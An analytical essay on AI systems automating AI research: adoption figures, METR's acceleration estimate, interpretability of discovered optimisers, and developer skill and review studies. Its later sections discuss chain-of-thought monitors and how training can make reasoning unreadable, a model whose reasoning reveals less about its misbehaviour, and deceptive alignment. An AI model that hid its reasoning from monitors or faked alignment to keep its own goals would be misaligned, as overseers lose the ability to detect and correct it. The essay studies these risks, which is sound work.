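Developers publish much more about how their staff use AI than about which components AI has designed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that, as of August 2026, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work, on a scale that Epoch AI developed. In work that Claude leads, a person makes a high-level request and Claude completes most of the task, while the person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. More than 90% of the work is at the level "AI collaborates" or higher.

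The definition does not specify who came up with the idea. "Replace AdamW with Muon in this training run" and "find a better optimiser than AdamW" could both be high-level requests for work that Claude leads, but only the second would be automated design of a learning algorithm.

Figures for code are higher still. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all say that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* reports that Claude writes more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code. Anthropic's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cautions that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

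Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, argues that the eightfold figure still implies a large gain in output. If each line is as good and as concise as before, all the standard economic models he tried predict that coding agents more than doubled a researcher's output. As a simple illustration, suppose output is proportional to code^0.4 × other work^0.6. With eight times as much code and the same amount of other work, output rises by a factor of 8^0.4 ≈ 2.3. But if AI needs twice as many lines for the same job, there is only four times as much useful code, and the factor drops to 4^0.4 ≈ 1.7. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

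An increase in researchers' output speeds up AI progress by a smaller factor, because experiments also need computing power. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, estimates that making all staff four times faster would make AI progress only about 1.75 times faster. Redwood considered a real fourfold increase very unlikely.

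OpenAI's research organisation logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. In June 2026, agents' total effort was still below people's. By mid-August, the median researcher using coding agents consumed more than $600 worth of model output a day at public prices, and the heaviest tenth of these users consumed more than $7,000. These figures measure how much OpenAI relies on agents but not how much the agents achieve, since an agent that spends all day on a failed idea adds as much effort as one that succeeds.

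Other OpenAI data are more relevant to design. OpenAI sorted its agents' activity into six phases of research, from choosing a direction to communicating findings. Use of agents grew across the phases, but high-level planning remained rare. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Anthropic, by contrast, has said that people are responsible for only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. The two companies may be counting different things, since an agent makes many small choices of direction within a project that a person chose.

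In one example from OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol started the post-training of Luna, a smaller model in the same family. A researcher gave Sol a loosely specified prompt, and it found the training configuration, selected graphics processors, launched the script and checked that the run was working. An OpenAI researcher said that a team of senior researchers might previously have done this. Jason Liu, another employee, later said that most of the configuration already existed from Sol's own post-training, and that Sol had to adapt it to Luna and run the job. He estimated that this would have taken two staff researchers perhaps another two weeks.

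Designing a recipe is harder than adapting one. Clark reports that in April 2026 the best systems scored 25–28% on PostTrainBench, where agents fine-tune small open models, compared with 51% for the versions human teams produced. Those agents, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, are older than Sol and had neither a finished recipe from a related model nor a frontier laboratory's resources.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

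Usage figures don't show whether models are improving faster. METR studied this question directly and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5, 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Mowshowitz notes that the data also covered pretraining, reinforcement learning and forecasts for a future model. Lorica writes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

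Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment for its assessments and relies on donations, though AI companies give it free use of their models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI uses to combine many benchmarks into one scale. METR compared the growth in Anthropic's scores since October 2025 with the growth from March 2024 to October 2025:

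| Estimate | Recent rate relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main calculation | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Progress over the past year ran at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate, which amounts to nearly two years' worth at the old pace. An earlier Anthropic document put the figure at about 1.7, and adding recent internal models raised it to 1.9. According to Mowshowitz, someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that there was one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace.

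METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. The public data can't show which explanation is right. Many of Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to their maximum scores, which makes recent progress harder to measure. The index covers tasks with clear answers, so METR is uncertain how far the acceleration extends to other work.

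The cause of the speedup is less certain than the speedup itself. METR guesses that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Counting 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 gives roughly the same figure. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thinks factors other than AI influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

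Earlier data show why it is difficult to identify the cause of an acceleration. Epoch AI reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. That speedup was as large as the one METR found at Anthropic, but it roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with a greater focus on reinforcement learning. A change in training methods may therefore have produced a speedup of this size before AI did much of the research. The earlier speedup doesn't inflate METR's estimate, since nearly all of METR's comparison period came after it.

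Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes a more specific objection. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used for training, but laboratories also use compute to test ideas. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more of this research compute so that they can test the extra ideas. Tadepalli uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

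where labour includes both human and AI work. Suppose that AI doubles effective labour and the company doubles its research compute to match. Progress then doubles, an increase of 100%. Doubling labour alone would have increased it by only 46%, because 2^0.55 ≈ 1.46. In Tadepalli's own calculation, AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration falls below 50%, and he argues that this doesn't depend on the exact formula.

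The objection makes sense for estimating what AI labour could do without more hardware. But without AI, Anthropic might not have had enough good experiments to run on the added compute, so an estimate of how much difference AI made should arguably include some of the compute's effect. METR reached its 80% figure by judgement rather than by formula, so the figure doesn't show how METR would divide this shared effect.

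### Code, research speed and the design of learning algorithms

These figures support three different claims, some with much more evidence than others. People often cite the figures together as evidence that AI is now building AI.

The claim that AI writes most of the code at leading laboratories is well supported. The companies' figures agree with each other and are consistent with AI agents' ability to do long engineering tasks. But the figures don't show who designed the learning algorithm, which may take up only a few lines among millions.

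There is also good evidence that AI speeds up research, though estimates of the effect vary widely. METR, which had better access to Anthropic than any other outside group has described, found a substantial effect that many people, including its own staff, had not expected. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. AI could produce a substantial speedup without inventing anything. If agents can write an experiment in an hour instead of a day, people can test many more of their own ideas. AI can also speed up training code. In one of Anthropic's recurring tests, Claude Mythos Preview made a small language model's training code 52 times faster without changing the learning algorithm, while a person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

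The public evidence is mostly against the claim that AI designs the learning algorithms in large training runs. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Clark thinks it more likely than not that AI will be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. He also wrote that AI "cannot yet invent radical new ideas", but he doubts that it needs to. He thinks that most progress comes from scaling up a system, finding what breaks and fixing it, and that agents are already good at much of that work.

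If Clark is right, automated research could advance quickly while the optimiser and loss function remain recognisable human designs. But if an agent makes many small changes to the schedule, the data mixture and the limits on each update, nobody may know why the combination works, even if every formula is still readable.

### What companies keep private

These conclusions about components rest on open-weight models, because the leading American companies rarely describe how they train theirs. OpenAI set the pattern in 2023, when it withheld GPT-4's architecture, size, training data and training method from its technical report. Outsiders don't know which optimisers developers used to train the current Claude, GPT and Gemini models, or whether an automated search found any of those optimisers. A company that discovered a much better update rule would have a strong reason to keep it secret.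 Muon became public because its inventors were working on an open contest.

METR's assessment narrows this gap only a little. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, which are the data most likely to show whether new learning algorithms contributed to the acceleration. Publishing everything might not have answered that question, since METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain about it.

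Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers can't check this finding. They also don't know how Anthropic divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had planned to check this division, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment before METR had reached a conclusion.

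Public and private statements can also differ in emphasis. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described research as much faster with AI's help, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the unpublished version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher figure as plausible. From figures in that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was accurate by that measure, but "roughly 2" would have told readers more. The difference affects how outsiders judge Anthropic's safety commitments. Separately, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) described it as plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

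METR's finding about autonomous contributions is the best public evidence of what happens inside AI companies, but it covers only one company, up to October 2026. It also does not rule out a more limited form of automated design, in which an agent finds a better loss function or update rule while a researcher chooses the problem, checks the result and approves it for the next large training run.

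## Studies of how well people understand automatically designed components

Before approving a loss function or update rule that an agent found, a researcher needs to understand it well enough to judge it. That can mean knowing what it computes, why it improves training, or how it will behave on other tasks and at larger scale. A researcher can know one of these without knowing the others.

### What a short formula reveals

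Lion's published program has six lines, so anyone can work out one of its steps by hand. But when it appeared, nobody had proved that it would reach a minimum of the loss, and the formula gave no sign that its advantage would shrink as language models grew.

A reader can learn more from DiscoPOP's formula about how the rule will behave in other settings, including its problem at small values of β, but only by working through the algebra.

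Researchers often have the same gaps in their understanding of human-designed methods. Adam's inventors published it in 2014 with a proof that it converges. In 2018 Sashank Reddi, Satyen Kale and Sanjiv Kumar found a mistake in the proof and a simple problem where Adam converges to a bad solution. In his paper on SwiGLU, now a standard part of large language models, Noam Shazeer offered no explanation for its success and attributed it to "divine benevolence". Moonshot AI's engineers knew exactly what Muon computes but still had to add a rule to limit attention scores when they grew out of control in a larger model.

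A human inventor usually has a reason for trying a method that other people can check. RMSProp, for example, divides the gradient by its recent size so that steps don't become too large or too small. An automated search may supply only a method and its score, so researchers have to look afterwards for the reason it works.

### Mechanisms inside learned optimisers

It is unclear even what rule a learned optimiser computes, because the rule depends on the weights of a neural network. *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms* (Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues, 2020) partly explains what four small optimisers compute. Each was a recurrent network that received only the gradient and was trained on a different problem. The largest problem was training a network of 82,250 parameters to recognise handwritten digits. Each optimiser beat momentum, RMSProp and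 Adam on its own problem, even though the researchers had chosen the settings for those methods from 2,500 random combinations.

To see what an optimiser was doing, the researchers froze its memory at one moment, fed it a range of gradients, and plotted how much each one changed the parameter. Known methods produce recognisable plots. Gradient descent gives a straight line whose slope is set by the learning rate. Gradient clipping, which limits the effect of very large gradients, flattens the ends of the line. Momentum, which carries past gradients forward, shifts the line up or down, and RMSProp changes its slope.

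They also studied how the memory changes over time. When the gradient is zero, the memory settles at a resting point. Near that point, the network behaves almost like a set of simple running sums:

v ← βv + αg

If β is 0.9, a gradient keeps 35% of its original effect after ten steps. This is ordinary momentum, and in some of the optimisers β exactly matched the best hand-tuned value.

The optimisers had also learned a soft form of clipping. Two of them followed a learning-rate schedule, because their memory drifted along a fixed path from the start of training regardless of the gradients. Large gradients also pushed the memory into a region where the plotted line was less steep, which lowered the learning rate. RMSProp has a similar effect but uses a different mechanism.

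Maheswaranathan and colleagues acknowledge gaps in their explanation. The digit-recognition optimiser used different learning rates for different layers, but it may have been responding to something else that varies between layers. They also had no complete picture of how the mechanisms work together. They suggested checking their understanding in future work by building a simple optimiser from the known mechanisms and seeing whether it performs as well as the network.

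Their plots would be harder to use on newer optimisers. Celo2's network has several inputs besides the gradient, so a single line can't describe its response. Comparing plots with known methods also makes familiar mechanisms easier to find than new ones.

### From a trained network to a two-line formula

*Discovered Policy Optimisation* did carry out this kind of check on a reinforcement learning rule. The researchers started from PPO, a standard human-designed algorithm that limits how far one update can change an agent's behaviour. For each action, PPO uses the ratio r, which is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and the advantage A, which measures how much better the action turned out than expected. Once r has moved too far from 1 in the direction that A favours, PPO stops pushing it further.

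The researchers replaced this limit with a small neural network, which they trained with evolution strategies on one simulated robot, an "ant". They gave the network only r, A and simple transformations of them, partly so that they could analyse the result. Because the network has only two underlying inputs, they could map how strongly the learned rule pushes at every combination of r and A.

Two features stood out on the map. For actions that turned out badly, the rule lowers the probability at first but pushes it back up if it has fallen too far, so the agent keeps trying them occasionally. For actions that turned out well, the push weakens gradually and almost disappears when the advantage is extreme, which may be a sign of an error in the estimate. The researchers reproduced both features with a penalty that they subtract from the agent's objective:

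penalty = ReLU(x − 2 tanh(x/2)), with x = (r − 1)A, if A is positive or zero

penalty = ReLU(x − 0.6 tanh(x/0.6)), with x = A log r, if A is negative

The table shows the push from this formula and from PPO with a common limit of 20%. A positive number raises the action's probability and a negative one lowers it.

| Advantage A | Ratio r | PPO | Discovered formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.94 |
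| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 0.13 |
| −1 | 0.9 | −1 | −0.97 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.34 |

The action in the third row has five times the advantage of the one above it but gets a much smaller push. In the last row, an action's probability has halved, and the rule pushes it back up.

The formula performed about as well as the network and better than PPO on most of the simulated robots, without new tuning. This is good evidence that the researchers had found the features that matter. The network's map also had sharp spikes near r = 1, but adding them to the formula didn't help, so the researchers suspect the spikes are a side effect of the network's form.

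The reason the rule works is less certain. The agent's choices stayed more varied during training than with PPO, so better exploration is a plausible explanation. However, the performance comparison doesn't isolate the effect of exploration. The researchers also warn that the rule may be fitted to details of the PPO code they started from.

Automatically converting a learned rule into a formula is hard when the rule has many inputs or a memory. Goldie and colleagues did not try it on the Learned Policy Gradient network. That network has 19 inputs, so a formula covering 20 time steps would need 380 variables.

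### Explanations of rules in reinforcement learning

DiscoRL's predictions have no preset meaning, but Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) found in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that they carry information about the near future, such as upcoming large rewards and how undecided the agent will be about its actions. This helps explain what the predictions represent, but not how the rule turns them into better behaviour. Luo tested cause and effect more directly by resetting the rule's memory. Agents then stopped learning well from small rewards, but this result explains only one part of the rule.

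Readable rules are easier to connect to existing knowledge. *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2021) describes a search that rediscovered temporal-difference learning and also produced improvements to DQN. Two of the resulting rules resembled recent human designs that stop an agent from overestimating future rewards. Researchers already knew why overestimation matters, so they had a likely explanation for the new rules. A rule that resembled nothing in the literature would be much harder to explain.

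### How theory caught up with Lion

Later in 2023, the year Lion was published, Lizhang Chen (not the Chen who led the search), Liu and colleagues published a theory of what Lion does in *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization*. They proved that Lion minimises the loss while keeping every parameter between −1/λ and 1/λ, where λ is the weight-decay setting.

This limit comes from Lion's update rule, which subtracts α(sign(c) + λθ) from each parameter θ at every step. The sign is never larger than 1 in size, so if θ is above 1/λ, the decay term λθ outweighs it and θ shrinks whatever the gradient. In one test with λ = 10, the predicted range was −0.1 to 0.1, and nearly all the parameters of an image network were within it after about 200 steps.

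Inside these limits, momentum can still make the loss rise temporarily, so the researchers could not base a proof on the loss alone. They instead found a Lyapunov function, a combination of the loss, the parameters and the running average m that never rises if the steps are very small. They found it by working backwards from inequalities that had to hold, "with some guesswork".

The theory also predicts how Lion will behave in new settings. If the best value of a parameter lies outside the limits, Lion can't reach it and the final loss will be worse. In a test problem where the best value is 1.5, this should happen once λ exceeds 1/1.5, or about 0.67. Lizhang Chen and colleagues found that the loss began to rise near that point, at a λ of roughly 0.6. An engineer can use this result, which was not obvious from the formula alone, to choose λ.

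However, it doesn't explain why Lion beats AdamW on images or why its advantage shrinks on language models. *Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* (2024) proved a bound on how quickly Lion approaches a solution, and the rate is the same as for ordinary stochastic gradient descent. Under this bound, halving the remaining error could take 16 times as many steps. Because the bound covers the worst case, it neither rules out nor explains an advantage in practice.

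The same theory later helped to explain Muon, an optimiser designed by people. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) extended the theory from single parameters to whole weight matrices and showed that Muon with weight decay limits the strength of a matrix's strongest direction, much as Lion limits the size of each parameter. Muon's inventors knew that evening out the strengths of different directions made training faster, but developers had begun to use Muon before this explanation appeared. Even when people design a method, developers may use it in a large training run before anyone understands it.

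Each of these explanations took a team of specialists and covered only one rule or a small family of rules. A search can produce thousands of candidates, and a company may adopt dozens of small changes at once. Most of those changes will never get this much attention, so understanding them will depend on the people who work with them every day.

### Developers learning a new library

AI assistance may make it harder for those people to develop the necessary skills. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this with 52 software developers, more than half of whom had at least seven years' experience. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, an unfamiliar Python library for running several operations at once. In one task, they wrote a timer that prints every second while other functions run. Half of them, chosen at random, had a chat assistant based on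 GPT-4o that could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The group with the assistant scored about four points lower on the 27-point quiz, which Shen and Tamkin report as a 17% difference. The gap was largest on debugging questions, according to Engineer's Codex. People need debugging skills to find faults in AI-written code. The assistant didn't save a statistically significant amount of time, partly because some developers spent more than 30% of the available time writing questions to it.

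The difference is 0.74 standard deviations. If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen developer from the group without AI would outscore one from the other group about 70% of the time. With only 26 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a lot. The researchers watched every screen recording and identified six patterns:

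| How the developer used AI | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Left all the coding to it | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Started alone, then left more and more to it | 35% | 22 minutes |
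| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 24% | 31 minutes |

These results are more tentative than the overall comparison. Each pattern had only about four people on average, and the developers chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked better questions. The developers without AI ran into more errors and had to solve them alone, which Shen and Tamkin think is why they learned more.

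The experiment measured learning over about an hour, and the researchers told participants to work as fast as possible. It doesn't show that experienced engineers lose skills they already have, or how people learn over months with a modern agent. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of real practice habits, found a change between cohorts that is consistent with more AI-assisted practice. Its data don't show that AI caused the change, and it relies on Shen and Tamkin's experiment for causal evidence.

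The results are still relevant to AI development, where engineers often have to learn unfamiliar code. An engineer who lets an agent replace the optimiser in a training program may never learn enough about the new one to recognise when it fails.

### Review comments in open-source AI projects

Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of declining attention in real projects. They studied 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI, comparing the first quarter of 2024 with the period from October 2025 to June 2026. They analysed pull requests, which are sets of code changes that developers submit for others to review. By the end of the period, 17% of pull requests had traceable signs of AI use, such as a coding agent's signature.

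The amount of code a typical regular contributor submitted rose from about 6,300 lines a quarter to 17,700. The share of pull requests reviewed by another person hardly changed, but reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. The table leaves out 42 accounts that submit very large numbers of changes. The per-request figures are the study's monthly totals divided by the number of reviewed pull requests.

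| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share reviewed by another person | 77% | 79% | 71% |
| Comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Lines per reviewed request | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Comments per reviewed request | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

Comments per line fell by more than half, but comments per request fell by only about a quarter, so most of the decline per line comes from larger requests. The decline per line still matters for oversight if the extra lines need as much attention as the old ones. They may not, because the line count includes automatically generated files and code copied from other projects.

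The gap in review rates between requests with and without detected AI use is also uncertain. It disappears when Bodkin and colleagues give more weight to projects with more active contributors. The review rate fell more clearly among the 42 high-volume accounts, from about 49% to 20%. But the researchers chose these accounts by volume and didn't check whether they used AI. In projects that were active throughout, these accounts' review rate was still 44% in June 2026.

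Other factors could explain part of the fall in comments. AI reviewers, whose comments the study doesn't count as human, may now catch the routine mistakes that people used to point out. Code may also contain fewer mistakes. The group with no detected AI use probably includes a lot of AI-written code, since OpenAI's Codex command-line tool leaves no trace by default. That could explain why comments declined in both groups.

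In the 332 projects that were active in every quarter, comments per line fell by about half for requests without detected AI use and by almost two-thirds for those with it. The increase in active projects, from 465 to 1,152, therefore doesn't explain the result.

Comments are also an imperfect measure of understanding, because a reviewer can read a change carefully and have nothing to say, or leave a trivial comment on code they don't understand. Bodkin and colleagues therefore treat a drop in comments as a reason to investigate, for instance through the comprehension audits they propose. The data come from public projects, and review inside the leading companies may be better or worse.

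### Researchers' accounts of their own work

Some researchers at those companies say they no longer read much code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". He also thinks researchers are losing the ability and the will to take ownership of model-driven work. Another OpenAI researcher, who writes under the name roon, said staff had no real choice but to have a second copy of GPT-6 Astra read what the first had produced. He thought people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and they realise they have no idea what they have been doing.

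There is little reason to doubt these admissions, since these people know their own working habits and what they say doesn't make their employers look good. But a few striking remarks don't show how common the habit is, whether it applies to the most important training code, or whether it has let more errors through.

### Whether AI's records and explanations can help

The case for optimism is that AI agents may be easier to oversee than people, even if nobody reads all their code. Chan and colleagues point out that agents produce logs, written reasoning and internal activations, a much fuller record than human researchers leave. They also compare AI tools to high-level programming languages. Programmers rarely read the machine instructions a compiler produces from their code, but these languages let them write more complex software that still mostly does what they intended.

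The comparison is only partly convincing. A compiler translates a precise program according to fixed rules, but an agent asked to "make training faster" has to decide what the request allows, and it may choose something the researcher would have rejected.

Logs can help reveal such choices. In InnovationEval, Claude Fable 5's logged reasoning revealed much more about why it repeated training runs than its write-up did. But the log was useful only because Owen and Bye examined it, and agents can produce far more text than their users have time to read. An AI system can search the logs for suspicious passages, but the researcher then depends on that system to notice them.

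AI can also explain its designs. Goldie and colleagues subjectively rated the interpretability of rules written by a language model as good, automatically extracted formulas as medium, and trained networks as bad. They rated the language model's rules as good partly because the model described each proposal in plain words. A model writes this description before the rule is tested, so the description explains why the rule might work, and the real reason for its success could be different.

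In Shen and Tamkin's study, the highest-scoring developers let AI write the code and then asked the AI questions until they understood the result, so AI explanations can help people understand if they make the effort. Researchers can also test an explanation by using it to make a prediction. For example, the theory of Lion predicted the weight-decay setting at which the loss would start to rise, which a simple experiment could check. Researchers could test an AI system's explanation of a new update rule in the same way before using the rule in a large training run.

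## What automated search selects for, and failures it has shown

In an automated search, the outer loop keeps a design if the model trained with it scores higher. An engineer who understands a new update rule can reject it for reasons unrelated to its score, but the search can't do this unless someone has built those reasons into the score. The loop therefore doesn't protect properties that nobody measured, such as whether people can read the model's reasoning, whether it copes with unfamiliar conditions, and what goals it has acquired.

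The effect of search on an unmeasured property depends on how the property is related to the score. If the two rise together, the search improves the property as well. If they are unrelated, the property changes at random. If keeping the property lowers the score even slightly, the search tends to remove it. No one can therefore tell from a high score whether the search has produced a dangerous design, though this doesn't imply that it will.

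### Two training rules with the same score

Readable reasoning is the property researchers have studied most. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. A second program, a monitor, can read this text and flag signs of misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, this can work far better than checking only a model's actions and answers.

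*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, explains why a model's written reasoning is informative. A transformer passes information upwards through a fixed number of layers. It can carry a result from the top layers back to the bottom ones only by writing it down as a token, so a long enough series of reasoning steps has to pass through the text. On easier tasks, a model could do without the text, but it often writes out its reasoning anyway.

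Suppose a search is choosing between two rules for training a reasoning model. Rule A rewards only correct answers. Rule B adds a reward if the written reasoning affects the answer. To compare the resulting models, an engineer stops each one partway through its reasoning and makes it answer at once. With invented numbers, the probability of the correct answer might be:

| Reasoning written so far | Model trained with rule A | Model trained with rule B |
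|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.20 |
| Half | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| All | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Both models end up 90% accurate, so a search that scores only accuracy would rate the rules equally, and it would choose rule A if that rule happened to reach 90.1%. But the first model's answer was practically fixed before it wrote anything. If a harmful action were fixed in the same way, the text might contain no sign of the decision.

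In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) compared real versions of these rules. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only correct answers. For 19 kinds, the reasoning's influence on the answer fell. For 17, it became harder for another model to work out the answer from the reasoning alone. Adding a reward for either property generally improved both and left accuracy about the same.

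Despite these results, monitoring could still work where it matters most. On the puzzles where the reasoning had little influence and was hard to follow, models trained to answer directly did about as well, so the task didn't require written reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think many of the most severe risks, such as sabotage that has to escape detection, will require more written reasoning than that. Accuracy and the informativeness of the reasoning can also rise together. On eight puzzles with especially uninformative reasoning, Yu and colleagues first trained the model on worked examples from a stronger one. With enough examples, the reasoning became much more informative and accuracy rose from about 0.3 to between 0.5 and 0.63.

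Korbak and colleagues list several design changes that could make a model's reasoning less readable, including much more reinforcement learning on final answers, rewards for short reasoning, and architectures that reason in internal numbers instead of words. An automated search might try any of these to raise a score or save computation.

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) rewarded GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, for short responses until its typical reasoning was about two-thirds shorter. On a set of difficult science questions, another model's rating of how well people could follow and check the reasoning fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4, and accuracy fell from 50.4% to 44.3%. A search that scored only accuracy would have rejected this change, but one that also rewarded low running costs might have kept it.

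Large commercial models are already becoming harder to monitor. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) found that some architectural changes make models better at reasoning without visible text. Reinforcement learning and model-written training data can also give models more control over what their visible reasoning contains. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, reports that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did about theirs. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) points out that OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote the 2025 position paper that asked developers to report such measurements.

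There is no public evidence that an automated search caused this decline. Human designers can evidently lose monitorability while pursuing better performance, though in this case they at least measured the loss.

### Goals that a model acquires in training

A model's goals are harder to measure than the readability of its reasoning. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, analysed models that search among possible actions for the ones that best meet some internal objective. They call such a model a mesa-optimiser and its objective the mesa-objective. The objective used in training, such as a reward, is the base objective. If a model with parameters θ behaves according to π(θ), training looks for

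θ⋆ = arg max O_base(π(θ)), where π(θ) = arg max O_mesa(π | θ)

The second maximum is over possible ways of behaving. The mesa-objective affects the outcome of training only through behaviour, so training can't distinguish two objectives that produce the same behaviour during training. For example, suppose an agent learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward, but lead to different behaviour in a maze with blue doors and other red objects. The most worrying case is deceptive alignment, in which a model understands the base objective and satisfies it during training only in order to protect a different objective of its own.

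A simple calculation suggests when training might produce a mesa-optimiser. Suppose training supplies P bits of optimisation, where one bit halves the remaining options, and the model faces N situations that each need different behaviour. A model that does x bits of searching by itself costs f(x) bits to create. The total optimisation available in each situation is

(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose training can apply 1,000 bits of optimization, and producing a model that does 20 bits of searching in each situation uses 500 of them. The remaining 500 are divided among the situations the model is trained on. With 10 situations, the searching model gets 500/10 + 20 = 70 bits per situation, while a model that does no searching gets 1,000/10 = 100. With 1,000 situations, the searching model gets 20.5 bits and the other gets 1. Training on very varied tasks should therefore favour models that search,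 though Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" mentions systems that design learning algorithms but sets them aside, and its analysis assumes that engineers control the base objective directly. If a search designs the loss function, engineers control only the score that the outer loop uses. That score may differ from what they want, the loss function may differ from the score, and the model's goal may differ from the loss function. Models trained with DiscoPOP scored well even though part of its loss curve slopes the wrong way, which shows that a loss function can differ from the score used to select it. Such a flaw would be harder to find in a trained network like DiscoRL's rule.

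The learning rule may also influence which goal a model acquires when several fit the training data. Hubinger and colleagues expect a bias towards simple solutions to favour mesa-optimisers. They expect a penalty on computation time to make mesa-optimisers less likely, but also to make those that do arise more likely to pursue a convenient substitute for the base objective. A search that changes the weight decay could alter the bias towards simplicity without anyone noticing, because the score measures only performance.

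Proxy tasks make the problem worse. Deceptive alignment requires a model that can reason about its own training, and the small models used in most searches can't do that. Testing them for hidden goals as part of the score would therefore reveal little about what the same learning rule does in a much larger model.

In principle, search could also help. Hubinger and colleagues suggest selecting models partly by their internal workings, or training a meta-learner specifically to prevent misaligned goals. They thought neither was possible with the techniques of 2019.

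The analysis is still mostly theoretical. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether a model needs internal search to pursue a coherent goal. OpenAI has since reported that an internal model sometimes considered during reinforcement learning how its actions might shape future models. Deceptive alignment would require this kind of awareness. But in some of the examples, the model added warnings or asked for an attempt to receive a negative reward, which look more like cooperation than deception.

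### Human selection and safety scores

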